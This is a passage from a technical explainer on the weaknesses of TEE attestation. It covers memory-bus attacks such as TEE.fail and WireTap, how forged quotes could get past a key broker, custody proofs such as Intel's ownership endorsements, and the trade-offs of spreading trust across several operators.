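Intel (2026) describes how its server processors encrypt what they send to the memory chips. The method, AES-XTS, combines the data with a secret key and the data's address in memory. In outline,

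*c* = Enc(*K*, *a*, *d*)

where *K* is the key, *a* the address, *d* the data and *c* the ciphertext. Nothing in the formula is random, so writing the same data to the same address gives the same ciphertext every time, as long as the key stays the same.

Someone who watches the memory bus, the wires between the processor and the memory chips, can't decrypt the data but can see when a value repeats. If a program always stores the answer to a question at one address, and the watcher sees the ciphertext once when they already know the answer is "yes", they can recognise every later "yes" stored there.

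Signing programs can leak their keys in this way. They often compute a signature by working through a secret number a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to choose an entry from a small table in memory. A watcher who knows the ciphertext of every entry can see which one the program fetches, and so learns those bits. ECDSA, a very common signature scheme, uses a new secret number for each signature, but anyone who learns that number can compute the long-term private key from that one signature.

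Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers avoided this problem because their encryption also used a value that changed with every write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that the server version dropped this protection to cover up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

Intel and AMD both try to hide the ciphertext from software. An Intel processor returns a fixed pattern to a hypervisor that tries to read a protected virtual machine's memory, and AMD's newest server chips have a similar feature. But neither measure stops a device on the bus, which reads the data after it has left the processor.

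### WireTap and TEE.fail

The first of the two attacks, WireTap, became public on September 30, 2025. Underhill reported in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (2025) that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted keys from the memory traffic of servers with DDR4 memory that ran SGX, Intel's older kind of TEE. They got a signing key in less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

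Four weeks later, a team with some of the same members published TEE.fail, an attack that works on newer servers with DDR5 memory and on the confidential virtual machines that most current services use. Chuang and colleagues monitored the memory bus on a hobbyist's budget, although earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000 and some TEE projects had argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could do it.

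Intel certifies one key for each server, and that key certifies the one that signs quotes. The researchers extracted the Intel-certified key from servers with the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's verification software gives. They could then certify their own signing keys and produce quotes for programs that had never run in a TEE. The Ritual employee's essay reports that one forged quote contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at the highest level.

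On AMD's latest server chips, the researchers instead recovered a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's signing code takes the same time whatever the key is, which protects it from an attacker who measures timing but not from one who can recognise ciphertext. The researchers didn't report extracting AMD's attestation key. *TEE Anchor* points out that Intel's is exposed because it passes through main memory.

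That difference does little to protect the company, because its payment key is also a signing key. An attacker who holds an AMD server may not need to forge an attestation. They could let the company verify the genuine signing program, wait for the program to sign a payment, and try to recover the key from the memory traffic.

Chuang and colleagues also got past the checks on NVIDIA's GPUs. Once they could forge the Intel half of the evidence, they could present a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They tried this with two applications built on dstack, the software that Phala and others use. Both applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, passed attestation while running with no TEE protection. A customer would have seen valid evidence for the CPU and the GPU, and then sent their documents to H′, a machine whose owner could read everything.

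A third attack from the same period, Battering RAM, interferes with memory traffic rather than only observing it. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which let them read and change protected data. Intel says an optional integrity mode on its newer processors gives additional protection against this. The processor stores a short check value with each piece of memory and uses it to detect changes to the contents. This mode is unlikely to stop TEE.fail, which only observes memory traffic and doesn't change it.

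### A forged quote at the key broker

Suppose an attacker buys a server, extracts its key, and contacts the company's key broker. The broker sends a fresh nonce. The attacker writes a quote containing that nonce, the measurement of the approved signing program, a current firmware version, and the hash of a public key whose private half is on the attacker's laptop. The signature leads back to Intel, so the quote meets every condition of the release policy. The broker encrypts the payment key to the attacker's public key and sends it.

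The other safeguards don't help much either. Tying the quote to the connection defeats a relay, but here the forger is at the other end of the connection and can fill in whatever value the broker expects. If the broker asks for a new quote every hour, the attacker can sign a new one every hour. Careful review of the company's signing program doesn't help either, because the attacker never runs it.

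WireTap reports a very similar attack on the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain whose programs process encrypted data. Its nodes shared a secret, and a new node received it after presenting a valid attestation. The researchers joined with a forged attestation and received the secret. In the TEE.fail study, Chuang and colleagues obtained Secret's master key by reading a node's private key directly from its enclave, without using a forged quote or the machine's attestation key. Preventing forgery alone would therefore not have protected the network, as long as an untrusted person could run a real node.

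Once somebody discovers a forgery, Intel can revoke the certificate of the machine whose key the attacker extracted. But *TEE Anchor* warns that reporting a compromised machine to the manufacturer and waiting for the revocation can take time. The broker's records would show only a successful check, so the company might not discover the forgery until it saw a payment it hadn't made.

### The manufacturers' position

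Neither Intel nor AMD treats these attacks as a flaw in its product. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Intel also doesn't plan to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM, and refers to its 2021 paper describing the limits of its memory encryption. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

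Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change how the processor's memory encryption works, so servers already in use will probably remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

The best argument for the manufacturers is that most of these servers are in guarded buildings. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, although critical of TEEs, describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. An outsider would have to get equipment past these controls, attach it to a live server and leave with the results. An employee could do this more easily but would risk being reported by a colleague. Rezabek and colleagues add that a cloud company caught attacking its customers' machines would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could expect to gain.

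This argument is reasonable if the company rents from a large cloud provider, because an attacker would have to get into the building to copy its payment key this way.

However, the guards have to be good. According to the Ritual employee's essay, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, so a technician left alone with a server for that long might be able to carry it out. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, acknowledges in *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) that the technology doesn't protect against all physical attacks and depends partly on the data centre's physical security.

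### When the untrusted party owns the machine

Guarding a building doesn't protect secrets from an operator who owns it. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use TEEs so that their users can trust the hardware instead of the operator. One is BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and profit by trading ahead of users, without being detected.

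The same applies to a model provider whose weights run in a customer's own data centre, where the customer controls physical access to the machines.

Ordinary users of private inference are somewhere in between. As Rezabek and colleagues point out, a service's operator knows where its programs run, but its users don't. The company might choose an inference provider because it advertises TEEs, without knowing whether the provider rents from Google or keeps servers on its own premises, as a dishonest provider would have good reason to do.

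According to the Ritual employee's essay, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could run a node or began to do so. WireTap had recommended such restrictions, advising against letting just anyone join as a trusted node.

### Proving who holds the machine

The company can do something similar by having its release policy require that the processor's identifier be on a list of machines in trustworthy hands. This can work even against forged quotes because, as *TEE Anchor* explains, the manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to its machine's identifier. An attacker who extracted a key from a server in a garage can use it to forge quotes for that server, but not for one in Google's data centre.

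An attacker can forge a quote from a listed machine only if they have had access to that machine, possibly before it was listed. For example, they might extract a server's key and then sell the server to a hosting company. *TEE Anchor* suggests that an organisation reset such keys when it installs a machine. On Intel servers, a factory reset creates a new platform identity, so an endorsement of the new identity won't match a quote forged under the old one.

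The company still has to get the list from someone, most obviously a large cloud provider. Amazon's signature on a Nitro attestation document is already a statement that Amazon holds the machine, because only Amazon can produce that signature. The attacks on Intel's keys don't let anyone forge it, but the company still has to trust Amazon.

Microsoft also signs for machines in Azure, through a virtual TPM whose certificates lead back to Microsoft, which gives customers better evidence of where a machine is. Their evidence of what is on it is weaker, because the hardware measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software, and the customer's own system is measured separately through the virtual TPM. Microsoft has published source code for that layer, but customers can't rebuild it and confirm that the result matches what is running.

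Google Cloud had no such signature for its ordinary Intel and AMD confidential virtual machines in the first half of 2026. Google publishes its firmware and signs the expected measurements, so a customer can check that a machine started with Google's firmware. But anyone can download the same firmware and start it on their own server, and the resulting quote would look the same. Google's managed service for containers, Confidential Space, does provide Google-signed tokens. The Ritual employee's essay also reported that Google was working on a way to tie quotes to its own machines, which might be ready by the end of June. *TEE Anchor*, which surveyed custody proofs in September, doesn't mention one from Google, so a customer would need to ask Google whether it is available before relying on it.

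AMD also offers cloud companies a key called the VLEK. AMD creates it for a particular company, whose machines sign attestation reports with it instead of with the chip's own key. A customer can then see which cloud company the report came from. AMD intends the VLEK for cloud providers, so it probably won't help a bank or a small hosting firm that wants to vouch for its own servers.

#### Intel's ownership endorsements

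Any machine owner can use Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines it as a signed statement that a machine with a particular identifier belongs to a named owner. The owner collects its machines' identifiers and signs an endorsement for each, or has someone else sign on its behalf. When a quote arrives, the verifier checks that the identifier in the machine's evidence matches the one in the endorsement, and reports the owner's name.

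The attacker with the garage could sign a valid endorsement naming themselves, so the company has to decide in advance whose signatures it accepts. It should also check that the signer is authorised to sign for the owner, since the two can be different organisations.

Endorsements can also go out of date. Bronk and colleagues define no way to revoke a single endorsement and instead recommend a short validity period, but Intel's own tool defaults to five years. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) describe how a dishonest data centre operator could carry an endorsed machine out of the building. The machine would keep passing the check from its new location until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory.

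Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking these endorsements. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first release, which could extract a machine's identifiers. By July 2026, the tools could also sign an endorsement and match it to a quote. Owners still have to use them, and in the first half of 2026 neither OVH nor OpenMetal, which both rent out suitable servers, signed for custody of its machines.

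#### Witnesses, TPMs and monitoring

If an owner can't or won't sign, somebody else might vouch for the machine. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared list that matches processors to places. Its plan has three levels:

- At Level 1, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a particular machine.
- At Level 2, the machine itself supplies cryptographic evidence of where it is running.
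- At Level 3, monitoring continues after the first check.

Only Level 1 was operating when the Ritual employee's essay appeared. Visiting each processor takes a lot of work, and the alliance has to approve additions by majority vote. The alliance's charter promises a public register, but it did not yet have an interface for outsiders to search it.

Level 2 would use a protocol that Rezabek and colleagues call Data Center Execution Assurance. It adds a second source of evidence, a TPM whose certificate comes from the cloud company. The program in the TEE puts a hash of the TPM's signing key into its quote. The TPM separately signs measurements of the same start-up process. The verifier sends a fresh nonce, checks both signatures, and compares the two sets of measurements. This is meant to stop an attacker from pairing a TEE in a garage with a TPM in a data centre.

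The researchers built a prototype on Intel servers rented from Google. On servers that a customer rents whole, their protocol can also check that nobody has altered the hypervisor, a check POE doesn't attempt. The protocol can't yet run on AMD's TEEs, because they don't record enough about what happens after launch. A quote from a physical TPM takes about 550 milliseconds, and *TEE Anchor* notes that using a TPM also exposes the system to attacks on TPMs.

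*TEE Anchor* proposes a simpler system, in which any organisation signs certificates for the processors it manages. It works much like POE but covers AMD and Arm as well as Intel, and lets the organisation revoke a machine's certificate immediately. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

| Custody proof | Who vouches for the machine | Which TEEs | Status in 2026 |
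|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro signature | Amazon | Amazon's Nitro enclaves | In use |
| Azure virtual TPM | Microsoft | Intel and AMD machines in Azure | In use |
| VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD | Available to cloud providers |
| POE | The owner, or a signer acting for it | Intel | Tools released |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for machines it manages | Intel, AMD and Arm | Prototype |
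| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of organisations | Machines its members have verified | Level 1 operating |

For the payment key, the company could start with a less ambitious defence, a list of the machines it will accept. It needs only one or two servers, so it could choose a provider it trusts, get the identifiers of those servers, and have the broker refuse all others. Chuang and colleagues mention such lists as the more restrictive of two defences. The company would have to update the list whenever the provider replaced a server. This approach would be much harder for private inference, because a customer's request may go to any of a large number of machines.

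### Attacks that leave the server closed

Proof that a server is in a guarded building doesn't rule out attacks by the host. The host still controls the hypervisor, and that control is enough for some attacks.

One of these, BadAML, uses the same kind of hardware tables in which auditors found a gap in Meta's WhatsApp system. The host supplies these tables, which can contain small programs that the operating system inside the TEE runs with access to all of its memory. A malicious host can therefore supply a program that reads or changes protected data. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the German company Edgeless Systems reproduced the full attack on an AMD server.

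Software can fix this weakness, unlike the one behind TEE.fail. The TEE can measure the tables or, like Meta's, verify them at start-up. Intel's firmware for virtual machines can also measure them. But the measurement helps only if the customer knows what value to expect, and Google had published no signed values for its tables when the essay appeared. Each platform has to make the fix separately, so an auditor should ask how the TEE handles these tables.

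Other attacks rely only on observation. A hypervisor can see some of what a confidential virtual machine does, such as when it uses certain parts of memory, and may be able to infer secrets from the pattern. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach give the example of SNPeek, which modifies the hypervisor to collect such traces. They prefer to defend against this by attesting the hypervisor as well, which would expose an altered one, though the customer would still have to decide which versions to accept.

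### When a government orders the operator to help

Software attacks are also easier to keep quiet than attacks that need a person with equipment in the server room. This matters if the operator is honest but has received a secret legal order. The Ritual employee's essay cites national security letters, and reports more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The US government can use these letters to demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. They are a weak example, since US law limits them to records such as subscriber and billing details. A government that wanted a customer's documents or keys would need stronger legal powers, but many governments have them.

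An order to a cloud company could require it to copy whatever leaves the TEE unencrypted, or to change the firmware it supplies. An order to a chip manufacturer could be worse because, as *TEE Anchor* notes, manufacturers know either the attestation keys or the secrets from which the keys derive. If a government obtained the key of a server on the company's approved list, it could forge quotes that passed the custody check without anyone opening the server. It would also need the cloud company's help, or some other way to direct the broker's connection to its own machine. The essay calls its own version of this scenario speculative and describes no case in which it has happened.

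TEEs do make secret orders to disclose customer data harder to carry out, though they can't rule them out. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, has described its purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". An ordinary host can comply with an order by copying a file, but the host of a TEE has to attack its own customer, and each employee who helps might tell somebody.

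### Using more than one operator

The company might protect itself by using several operators in different countries. Whether this helps depends on what it wants to protect. Suppose each of *n* operators independently has a probability *p* of being dishonest or acting under a secret order.

If the company wants correct results, it can ask all of them to compare an invoice with its contract, and pay only if they agree. One honest operator is enough to expose a false "match", so a false result gets through with probability at most

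*p*ⁿ

But every operator has to read the invoice and the contract, and any one of them can leak the documents. The probability that at least one is in a position to do so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is 5%, going from one operator to three makes the answer more reliable, because the first probability falls from 5% to about 0.01%. It also makes the documents less private, because the second probability, the risk of a leak, rises from 5% to about 14%. With ten operators, that risk is about 40%.

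But a payment key doesn't have to be in one place. With multi-party computation, several machines can sign together without any of them having the whole key. If the company divides the key among three operators so that any two can sign, a thief needs two of the three. If each operator has the same 5% chance of being untrustworthy, the chance that at least two are is about 0.7%.

The method requires a little extra time and network traffic for one signature, but much more for a language model to read an invoice. The calculation also holds only if the operators fail independently. Three operators in one country could receive the same order, and three servers with the same kind of processor have the same weakness.
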